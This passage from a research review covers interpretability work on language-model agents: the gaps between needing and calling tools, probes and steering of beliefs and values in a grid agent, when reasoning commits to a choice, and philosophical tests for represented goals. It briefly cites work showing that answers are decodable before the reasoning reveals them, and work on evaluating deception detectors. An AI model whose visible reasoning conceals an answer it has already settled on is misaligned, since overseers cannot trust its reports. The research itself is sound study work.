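### When a model needs a tool but doesn't call it

If an agent chose tools as means to an end, we would expect it to call one when it couldn't reach the answer alone. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested this in four models. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question if it failed at least once. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic questions or a search tool for factual ones.

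The models' tool calls didn't match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator for 2,085 arithmetic problems but used it on only 526 of them. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 of the 3,422 problems it could reliably solve alone.

Cheng and colleagues could use probes to predict from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, quite accurately for arithmetic and less accurately for factual questions. Most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one occurred where the probe had correctly predicted whether a tool was needed. They also compared the activation direction that predicts the need with the one that predicts the call, and found the two nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, just before the model acts. They call this a gap between knowing and doing.

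It may be too strong to say that the model "knows" it needs a tool, because long sums are harder than short ones and a probe could predict the need from the length of the problem. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the need is only correlational, because they could steer the call but had no output that would show whether the represented need had changed. Even if the directions for the need and the call are perpendicular, one could still influence the other, since earlier layers could use one to compute the other. The study also counts a model as needing a tool when it answers correctly nine times out of ten, although answering directly may be reasonable if calls take much time or money.

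The information is useful even if the model doesn't use it. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked calls according to the probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar signal in six models, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked poorly. Two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, which reduced the larger one's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%.

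The tool-call vector could explain such a gap. If the template creates the tendency to call and the wording of the request suppresses it, the decision can depend little on any estimate of whether the model can answer alone. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's tendency to search hardly varied with how well known a question's subject was. Once steering had raised the overall rate, the calls were concentrated on obscure subjects, so information about whether a search is needed can affect the decision when the model is closer to calling.

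### Means to an end or a final switch?

The tool-call vector explains the last step before an action better than it explains how the agent chooses a way to reach its goal. It promotes calls to search engines, databases and email alike, so it can't represent the particular result a call is meant to achieve. Steering towards a call also made Qwen3-4B set the volume when the user wanted a song. Stopping a call doesn't determine what the agent does next, since it could then answer from memory, ask a question or decline. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) notes that earlier studies didn't work out which of the remaining actions a changed decision leads to.

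Chains of calls are a better place to look for actions taken as means to an end. An agent may look up a user's record only to get an identification number that it needs to find an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-32B to predict which calls supply information to which later ones. Its AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a baseline that used only the order of the calls. But the probe needs activations from both calls, so it doesn't show that the model already represented the second call when it made the first. Patching the activations at the earlier call slightly changed the probe's later output but never changed the call the agent made.

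Gong and colleagues traced the tool-call vector to groups of features, but they say they haven't resolved how the model computes it from the prompt and the meaning of the request. If the agent calls a search tool as a means of finding a missing fact, one earlier state should represent which fact is missing, another should represent what the search would return, and the vector should depend on both.

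An experimenter could test this by putting the missing fact in the prompt, which removes the need for a search, or by changing the tool's description so that it no longer covers the subject. Either change should weaken the vector. Learned associations between wordings and tool calls might produce the same result, so the experimenter would also have to intervene inside the model. If the agent has two search tools, swapping its internal representations of what each tool returns should make it call the other tool, while its representation of the missing fact stays the same.

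## Do an agent's beliefs and values explain its moves?

A person who drives into a dead end may believe the road goes through, may want something at the end of it, or may turn in despite knowing it is a dead end and wanting nothing there. Two research teams with some members in common have tried to make the same distinctions inside a language-model agent. They separate what the agent believes about the world, how it values the possible outcomes, and how its beliefs and values together produce an action. Both teams studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in text versions of grids like the one at the start.

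### Moves compared with the shortest route

Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid, with one token per square, and let it reason briefly before each move. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the goal, which was true of 97.3% of moves on 7×7 grids but only 78.7% on 15×15 grids. The model made no mistakes on grids without walls, but its accuracy was 66.6% in mazes with a single route. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't depend on a fixed bias such as moving right.

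When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It picked up the useless key described earlier in 17% of runs, but it was more likely to take a useless key when doing so didn't lengthen its route. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

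The agent's moves could mean that it values keys. But they could also mean that it believed it would need one, since the instructions still explained how keys open doors.

### Does the agent act on the map inside it?

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to find out how the model represents the grid. Given a square's coordinates, a probe predicts whether the square holds a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. A small non-linear probe was right for about 70% of squares. The decoded maps place the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they often misplace walls.

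The researchers then worked out the shortest routes on each decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence that an agent's beliefs and values explain its moves is weaker than it looks, because the decoded maps predict the moves less well than the real grid does. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. Some moves that are mistakes on the real grid will also be optimal on a blurred map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid. In the single-route mazes, where only one direction is ever right, just 37.4% of mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. The decoded maps predicted moves better than the real grid when a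 move counted as correct if it suited any of several likely positions, but more moves pass this looser test whatever the agent believes.

The decoded map was 75% accurate before the agent reasoned and 60% accurate after. A separate decoder, which predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It predicted longer sequences better before reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because real routes often continue in the same direction.

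Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the next action. However, the probes read only three tokens at each stage. The model can also attend to the grid in the prompt throughout its reasoning, so it may not need to retain a map of the grid until the end.

To test whether the model uses this information, they patched in activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it, but at the grid's own tokens this is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. No experiment has shown that later computation uses the decoded map, so it doesn't yet qualify as a representation by the definition used here.

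### Dividing a bad move into two kinds of loss

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an estimate of the agent's values. They recorded 3,194 decisions on a 9×9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They used probes for the agent's position, the key and the door to estimate a probability for each of the 142 possible states, and they call these probabilities the agent's belief.

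They estimated the values by inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with an agent's actions and looks for values that would make sense of them. Okcu and colleagues assumed that the value of a state is a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, g(s) = θ · φ(s), and that the agent favours moves that lead to more valuable states:

p(a|s) = e^{g(s_a)} / Σ_b e^{g(s_b)}

This is the softmax function again, applied to the value of s_a, the state that move a leads to. The researchers adjusted the weights θ to make the agent's actual moves as probable as possible.

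An agent's beliefs and values determine the expected regret of a move, which is how much value the move loses on average compared with the best move in each state. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to being in state A and 0.4 to being in state B. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent goes right.

An agent that knew the state would always get 1. Going right has an expected value of only 0.4, so the expected regret is 0.6. But the agent didn't know the state, and the best it could have done with its belief was to go left, for an expected value of 0.6. The regret therefore has two parts:

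R = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
I = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best move given the belief. I is the value of perfect information, the loss from uncertainty about the state. If the agent had gone left, R would have been 0, and the remaining regret of 0.4 would have come entirely from its uncertainty.

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for moves that the model made without reasoning and for moves that it made after reasoning.

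| Average over decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| R in states the probes had not trained on | 0.316 | 0.199 |

R fell by 43% after reasoning, even though the probes located the agent much less accurately. The square they rated most likely was within one step of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs and values without giving it a more accurate representation of the grid.

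### Values fitted to the moves they explain

The main weakness of this design is that it infers values from the same kind of behavior they are meant to explain. If an agent keeps walking to the key, the fitting procedure will give the key's square a high value. Saying that the agent went there because it values the key then only restates what it did. A perfect fit would make R nearly zero whenever the belief was accurate, so R partly measures how badly the value model fits.

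The fit is poor. In states left out of the fitting, the values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it. Guessing at random among four moves would be right 25% of the time, and always naming the most common move would do better. A large R before reasoning may therefore mean that the agent ignored its values, or that the researchers inferred the wrong values. The values fit the moves better after reasoning, which could also explain the fall in R.

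The two value models are also on different scales, because the researchers fitted them separately. Halving all the values in one model would halve R without changing any moves. The share of regret due to R doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell from 69% to 46%. But some of that fall comes from I, which grew as the probes' predictions became less certain. The agent could still see the whole grid, so the uncertainty may be in the probes more than in the agent.

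As a control, Okcu and colleagues replaced the agent's moves with those of a perfect planner and fitted the same kind of model to the same activations. In a grid with four rooms, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves correctly, and the method can recover values when moves follow from them. A perfect planner's moves follow from values by definition, since each one reduces the distance to the goal, but the agent's moves may not come from ranking neighbouring squares.

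Assuming that the agent wants to reach the goal seems to predict its moves better than the fitted values do. Across many points in the agent's reasoning, the move it preferred at each point was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. This is an easier test than predicting the exact move, because more than one move can be on a shortest route, but the difference in accuracy is large.

Three moves into walls give more direct evidence of a gap between belief and action. When the researchers asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, so the question may have prompted the model to use information that it hadn't used when it moved.

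### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the agent's preferences among moves as it reasoned through 1,276 decisions. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate answer each time, and recorded the probability of each move. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

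Commitment here means the point after which the preferred move never changes again. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. When a final choice also appeared in the text, it nearly always came after commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. Commitment came later than would be expected from the tool-choice probes, which could predict a tool call before the reasoning began.

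Commitment in this sense can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the agent still had an 8.9% chance of changing its preference at least once. The point of commitment is therefore just the agent's last change of preference, and the agent may not have reached a state that prevented further changes.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a sharper transition in the same model on mathematics, logic and science problems. The largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The difference may come from the tasks and definitions. Scalena and colleagues looked for the largest jump and excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning.

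The model has mostly settled on its answer by this point, but the text it writes afterwards can still change that answer. They call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer, which is too strong. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the later text on difficult mathematics problems, the answer survived in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered the earlier text. But when they altered half of the numbers in the later text, the answer survived in only 72% of runs.

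How early a choice settles also depends on the task. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models and could decode the final answer long before the text revealed it, especially for easy recall questions. On difficult science questions, the models worked out more of the answer as they reasoned. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that the early signal did not reproduce in a model with 7 billion weights. Just before that model mentioned an option it would later reject, a probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. These numbers are tentative because one of the experiment's controls failed, but they suggest that a probe can pick up the model's next word rather than its decision.

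Mistaken beliefs about nearby walls, the key and the door can't explain most of the model's changes of preference. Okcu and colleagues compared the model's answers to six questions about these facts at 682 such changes, and the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 cases. However, the questions didn't cover where a longer route leads. For example, the model may have correctly represented the way up as open throughout, and only later computed that it ended in a dead end.

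### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

To test what controls the model's choice, Okcu and colleagues gave it the prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. The model mostly followed the reasoning. The move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

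A single sentence could also redirect the agent. The researchers added a remark that named the agent's second choice as the correct move on a second look at the grid. When the move the agent would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, the remark always changed the agent's preference to the move it named. When the probability was 0.95 or above, this happened 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. However, the agent had to answer immediately, so it had no chance to check the suggestion and reject it.

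Editing activations worked much less well. A probe on the last 12 tokens before the forced answer could read how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But adding a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at those tokens produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state of the 12 tokens at one layer with the state from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

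The contrast shows that the text strongly influences the move, but it is not a fair comparison of text and activations. The added sentence named a move and was available to every layer. The probe measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured, so there was little reason to expect edits at the same place to control the move.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in several language models. In every model, the direction that best detected a concept was different from the one that best changed it. Okcu and colleagues say their results don't show that the models don't use the detected information.

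### Measuring values without the agent's moves

A better test would estimate the agent's values from evidence other than the moves they are supposed to explain. Experimenters could measure how many extra steps the agent will take to collect various objects in one set of grids, then predict its route past the same objects in new grids. If the instructions made an object worthless, its estimated value should fall. As in the test proposed for the cheese maze, raising that value inside the model should also change which object the agent pursues.

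Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, avoided the circularity by calculating the value of each move from the task. Their agent moves through a 5×5 grid, sees only the adjacent squares and remembers those it has seen. A move's value depends on how many steps would remain to the goal, given what the agent has discovered so far. Linear probes read these values from three models. GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move on 37.5% of occasions when the probe ranked the best one first. The reverse, in which the model chose the best move but the probe ranked another first, almost never happened.

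This is better evidence of a gap between information and action, because the values don't depend on what the agent did. But they are the task's values, which may not be the agent's. A model can encode that a move brings it closer to the goal without that information affecting its choice.

Luo and colleagues also tried to make the models act on this information. Adding the probe's direction had little effect. They had more success using the change in activations that occurs when a square is marked as blocked instead of free. They related this change to the change in the moves' values. With these edits, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on 64 of 100 test maps instead of 58, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30 instead of 14. However, an edit learned from blocked squares may make the model believe that a route is closed without changing its values. The researchers also replaced moves into known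 obstacles with the probe's best legal move, so the edits may not account for all the improvement.

The most convincing evidence of values that predict new choices comes from outside the grids. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks at a time, such as writing a story or solving a problem, and gave each task a score based on how often the model chose it. These scores also come from choices, but a linear probe trained on them predicted the scores of other tasks with a correlation of 0.87, and of tasks on topics absent from its training data with a correlation of 0.83.

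The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. It normally scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes text didn't show this reversal, so the content of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain it. The researchers could move the rate at which the model chose the first of two tasks from about 1% to 99% by adding the probe's direction to the words describing that task and subtracting it from those describing the other. The same vector therefore predicts the model's choices, tracks changes in its preferences and can be used to change what it chooses. Nobody has shown this for the values inferred on the grid.

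Other researchers have found signals that resemble the value estimates used in reinforcement learning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe needed less than 1% of the activations in a layer. Setting the most important 1% to zero in one early layer of a Qwen model lowered its score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while setting random activations to zero made little difference.

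These activations represent an expectation of success, which is different from a preference for one outcome over another. Xu and colleagues also warn that the chosen activations may overlap with unusually large ones, so removing them could just damage the model in general. Recall of facts was largely unaffected, which is some evidence against this.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a related signal in models trained with reward in a maze. A vector made from punished runs also promoted words for failure and impossibility in unrelated tasks, and it aligned with negative emotion concepts. The training seems to have used an existing representation of how well or badly things are going. Such a signal could help an agent evaluate its progress, but it is too general to determine which way the agent turns.

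In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) created a difference in value between two places and then observed which one a model chose. The model first wrote passages about the places, which had meaningless names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers had it process the text again while they added a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states to the passages about one place. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model where it wanted to continue. The text was the same in every condition, so only the stored activations could carry the difference.

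In five of the seven models tested, the choice reliably shifted towards a place paired with pleasant steering and away from one paired with unpleasant steering. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the models seem to store the value as a property of the place. In one family of models, the effect was small until the stage of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In these experiments, the value came before the choice and helped cause it, but the experimenters supplied that value. An agent on the grid would have to work out for itself what each move is worth.

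## What would count as a goal represented inside a network?

Writing a false position into the cheese channels sends the mouse to the wrong place, and the "rabbit" features at the line break shape the words that lead up to the rhyme. Whether either result shows a represented goal depends on what counts as a goal, and people disagree about that even for a thermostat. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "goal" in a deliberately broad sense and finds it plausible that a thermostat has the goal of having a room at 70 degrees. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, calls such talk mere metaphor. Each account of goals suggests a different experiment on a network.

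### A separate goal and a process that pursues it

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post by Mark Xu, distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from goal-directed mechanisms. A system's behaviour is goal-directed if assuming a goal helps us predict what it will do. Its mechanism is goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The part that holds the goal should be relatively compact, and the process should succeed in a broad range of environments. How far ahead the process looks doesn't matter, because a far-sighted agent and a near-sighted one may differ only in their discount factor.

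To test this on the grid, an experimenter would look for a small set of activations or weights that represents the key and replace it with one that represents a coin. The marker should then go to the coin, even on layouts that weren't used to find the original set. If the experimenter has to change weights throughout the network to redirect the marker, the network has no separate goal in this sense.

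The post conjectures that a system that appears to have a simple goal will represent that goal explicitly. It leaves open how much optimization can be done in advance during training and stored as heuristics.

### One state that selects an action and ends it

The Humean theory of motivation explains an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Wiegman builds on the philosopher Michael Smith's version of the theory and derives two conditions for explaining behaviour by a goal. The agent must select the behaviour because it has information that the behaviour will bring the goal closer, and the behaviour should normally stop once the agent registers that it has reached the goal. A goal is a single representation that explains both why the agent selects the behaviour and why the behaviour stops. If I want a cold beer, I walk to the fridge when I know there is beer in it and go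 somewhere else when I know there is none. The same desire determines where I go and when I stop looking.

A clothes dryer on a timer has no such state, because nothing in it registers whether the clothes are dry. A thermostat does stop at the right temperature, but in Wiegman's view it has no information that heating will warm the room, since it was built on that assumption and can't represent any alternative. The Sokoban network does better because it can register that a route is blocked.

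Wiegman thinks anger can select some actions, such as a harsh response, without any representation of what the action is supposed to achieve. In experiments on displaced aggression, an experimenter annoyed some participants during a difficult task. Later, an assistant made reading mistakes and politely told some participants that they had done worse than average. Only people who had been through both experiences gave the assistant a bad evaluation, and Wiegman doubts that they wanted to harm the assistant.

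A network's moves might similarly follow a signal that grows stronger towards the key, while something unrelated ends the walk. Most of the games in these studies would not reveal this, because the episode ends when the target is reached and the network never has to stop by itself. An experimenter could let the game continue after the marker reaches the key, then repeat it with a different square written into the supposed goal state. If that state controls both the route and the stopping place, both should change together.

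### An action that depends on what its outcome is worth

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts on beliefs and desires, even though it can't tell us what it wants. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate a criterion they proposed in 1990. We should explain an action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it rests on a rational combination of a belief about the action's effect and a desire for the outcome. An experimenter can change the belief by altering what the action leads to, and the desire by altering what the outcome is worth, for example by making it worthless (outcome devaluation).

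In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters either let it eat until it is full or pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, a method that *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. If it pressed for the sake of the food, it should now press less. If pressing is a habit, it should continue, because nothing has made the pressing itself unpleasant. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less if their training was moderate but keep pressing if it was extensive.

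The rat may need to find out that its tastes have changed. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill describes a version of the test in which the lever still worked after illness had made a rat averse to sugar solution. The rat at first pressed as vigorously as one that liked the solution, and stopped only after it had encountered the solution again and avoided it. Butterfill takes this as evidence of purpose, since the rat seems to have pressed for something it still wanted until it discovered its aversion. Heyes and Dickinson report a similar effect in rats that had learned to work for sucrose while hungry. Making them thirsty changed their behaviour only if they had previously had sucrose and food pellets while thirsty. An animal can therefore fail the test because the experimenter hasn't yet changed the desire.

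Other behaviour is more clearly not goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal for food, although every peck cancelled the food. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. The food then returned, the signal became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked in order to get food, getting food without pecking should not have restored the pecking.

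An animal or network can represent a goal without having sentence-like thoughts. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that learned links between actions and outcomes can capture decisions based on beliefs and desires. This matters for neural networks, which are built from weighted connections.

### Goals that come from training

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that whether a system has a goal depends on how it learned. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned from the correct label for each picture, while DQN, a network that plays Atari games, learned from the game score. Feedback shaped both networks, so both have parts with functions. On this account, only DQN has a goal, because its learning used information about how its outputs affected later inputs and favoured outputs that led to more reward over a whole episode.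 A network trained on labelled examples to copy DQN's moves would have no goal, even if it played identically. DQN would keep its goal even if its weights were frozen after training.

On this account, we test for a goal by examining the training process, and no experiment on activations can change the result. The mouse has a goal even when it walks past the cheese to the corner, which is a failure by the standard set in training. A language model trained only to predict the next token has no goal, because its outputs during training don't affect its next inputs. Leela is harder to classify because it learned by imitation, but from games that the engine had played with its own network.

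The account identifies which systems have a standard of success, but leaves open whether anything inside them represents the outcome. Butlin says that it is not meant to explain what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act in a goal-directed rather than a habitual way, so it doesn't compete with the other accounts.

### Desires as well as concepts

Chalmers argues that interpretability should identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because features for "kill" and "humans" could be active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war breaking out might believe it has happened or have it as a goal.

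The ideal result would be a log of the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, one line might record the goal of winning, and the next might record a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. The look-ahead experiments on Leela could at most provide evidence for the judgement, not for the goal.

Chalmers discusses the principle that a system desires an outcome if it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. An experimenter can test this by giving the network a false belief and checking whether its action would succeed in the world as the network represents it. The redirected mouse fits this principle well if the edit changed a belief, as the experiment's critic suggested. Its desire for cheese might then have no activations of its own. Chalmers expects currently active attitudes to be in a network's activations and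 standing ones to be in its weights.

Chalmers also points out that causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates facts in language models, doesn't yet apply to desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why desires are hard to identify from behaviour. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually guess an animal's desires, such as feeding or fleeing, but with language models we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires.

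### Four things that people call a goal representation

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "goal representation" for four different things, which a single network could have in any combination.

A group of activations might encode the target's location, such as a key in column 4, for later layers to use. Overwriting those activations would send the marker to another square. But a network trained to avoid keys would need the same information.

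A network would represent a future outcome if it had an internal state that stood for the marker being on the key's square. If that state influences the present move, it is a plan by the definition used here. But a network can also represent an outcome that it only predicts, as when a language model outputs "an" because "accountant" is likely to follow.

A state that ranks outcomes would make the marker go to the key instead of a coin. Editing that state should change which object the marker pursues without changing where the network represents the objects as being or what it predicts each move will do. The best example so far is the direction that Gilg and colleagues used to predict and control which tasks Gemma 3 27B chose.

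A preference can also be built into the weights or dynamics. For example, the weights might cause the network to start every route from whichever square holds a key. No activation would represent the preference, so an experimenter could alter it only by changing the weights.

On Xu's account, a represented outcome or a ranking state could count as the goal if an optimization process uses it, but a preference spread through the weights could not. Wiegman's account requires a represented outcome that also selects the behaviour. Heyes and Dickinson's test checks whether the value of an outcome can change separately from the action, which a ranking state would make possible. For Butlin, a preference in the weights is enough if the right kind of training produced it.

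### How to make a key worthless to a network

A trained network doesn't get hungry or ill, and reward is usually not part of its input, so setting the reward for reaching the key to zero doesn't change its behavior if the weights stay fixed. We could continue training in the same maze without the reward, but unrewarded practice would also weaken a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) suggests either removing the reward in a separate phase or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

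Suppose we change the key's reward in a separate phase. We first train a network on many layouts that contain a key and a coin, each worth 1. In the test layout, the key is six moves away if the marker starts by going up, and the coin is six moves away if it starts by going down. With γ = 0.9, as in the earlier example, both first moves have a value of 0.59. We then place the marker on a key in an empty room, give a reward of −1, and train the network on this experience alone. Finally, we freeze the weights and return to the test layout.

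If the network calculates a move's value from the current worth of its outcome, up is now worth −0.59 and down is still worth 0.59, so the marker should go down at once. If the network stored a value for each move, the value for up is still 0.59 because nothing in the empty room has corrected it, and the network should still choose up about half the time.

Passing this test doesn't require look-ahead. The successor-representation agent described earlier doesn't search, but it has a state that ranks outcomes, so it would pass. The weight for the key's square would drop from 1 to −1, and the agent would recalculate its values from its stored table. A network that does search could still fail if its weights make it always start routes from the key.

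Unlike a table of values, a neural network uses the same weights on every layout, so the penalty might damage the network in general or teach it only to back away from a nearby key. We therefore need to put an identical copy through the same training with a third object in place of the key. This copy should still choose the key and the coin equally often. The devalued network should reach the coin as efficiently as before and avoid the route to the key from the first step. If it has learned only to avoid nearby keys, it will set out towards the key and turn back near the end.

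The experiments with thirsty rats suggest another check. We place the marker one step from both objects. If it still takes the key, the devaluation hasn't worked and the main test is uninformative. If it avoids the key here but still heads for a distant one, the network's longer routes don't depend on the key's value. This could easily happen in a network with separate outputs for moves and future reward, like the Sokoban network. Starting on the key favours no particular move, so the extra training may change mainly the reward estimate.

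The test would be worth running at several stages of training, since extensive practice can turn a rat's action into a habit. But a failure wouldn't show exactly what had replaced the goal. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition instead of equating them with model-free reinforcement learning.

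If we tell a language-model agent that keys are worthless and it then ignores them, it may only be following the instruction or continuing the text in a predictable way. Schulz and Scheuber raise this problem for an experiment in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after traumatic stories and fell after relaxation texts. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and these models predicted the direction and size of the changes. Schulz and Scheuber therefore prefer to induce states through the consequences of an agent's own actions. In our test, the agent could first play a game in which it loses points each time it picks up a key, without any text that calls keys bad.

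Behaviour alone would not locate the goal, so we would also compare activations from runs in which the key is worth 1 with those from runs in which it is worth −1. We would then copy the activations that differ from one run into the other. As in the two-object test proposed for the cheese maze, this should reverse the marker's choice without changing the positions that probes read. A network that passes only the behavioural test stores the worth of the outcome separately from the moves that lead there. If it also passes this internal test, we have found a state that ranks outcomes.

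### The accounts applied to four cases

The table applies each account to the evidence from the earlier sections. The rhyming model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the grid agent is GPT-OSS-20B.

| | Maze mouse | Sokoban network | Rhyming model | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers have located | The position of the cheese | Planned routes; the preference for targets seems to lie in the weights | A future word | A map that probes can read, with no proven use |
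| Xu: a separate goal and a process that optimizes for it | One edited activation redirects the mouse; search untested | The network searches for routes, but nobody has found a replaceable objective | Swapping the planned word redirects the line; search untested | Patching a single layer never changed the move |
| Wiegman: one state selects the action and ends it | Edits change the route; stopping untested | Routes both start and end at targets; changing both with one edit untested | The planned word shapes the line and ends it; reaching it another way untested | Untested |
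| Heyes and Dickinson: the action depends on the worth of the outcome | Untested | Untested | Untested | Took a needed key in every run but a useless one in 17% |
| Butlin: training sensitive to later effects | Yes, through reward for reaching the cheese | Yes, through reward for solving levels | Not through next-token training; role of later training untested | Not through next-token training; role of later training untested |
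| Chalmers: a desire, not only a concept or belief | Edits fit a false belief about position | Routes that connect first win, even if they are longer | "Habit" can replace "rabbit", so the word may only serve the rhyme | Fitted values predict fewer than half of the moves |

The grid agent experiment comes closest to a devaluation test. Removing the locked door made the key useless, and the agent then picked it up far less often. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on what the key is for. But the agent could see that there was no door, so a learned association between doors and keys could have produced the same drop. The key was also only a means of reaching the goal, and nobody has tested where the agent goes when the goal square itself is made worthless.

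Researchers can't run this test on the existing mouse and Sokoban networks, because each was trained with only one kind of target. They could train a new Sokoban network on levels with red and blue targets and more targets than boxes, so that it can choose between them. They could then devalue red by starting some levels with a box already on a red target and giving a penalty. If a target's value influences how the network builds routes, the routes that extend backward from red targets in the path channels should weaken before the player's first move. If those routes stay as strong as before and the player still pushes the boxes to blue, the network must rank the targets at a later stage.

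## Can goal-directed action be explained without a represented goal?

Searching a network for its goal makes sense only if the network might represent one. Some philosophers and AI researchers think we can explain goal-directed action without finding a represented goal. Others reply that such an explanation leaves out what causes the action.

### Goals that earn their place by predicting

In 1971, Dennett claimed only that ascribing desires to a chess computer helps us predict its moves. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as rational has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. On this view, if the marker on our grid reaches the key on thousands of layouts, and we can predict its moves by assuming that it wants the key, then it does want the key, whatever its activations look like.

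This seems to make it too easy for something to count as having desires. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern gives us no new predictions, because we already knew it wouldn't move and chose them to fit.

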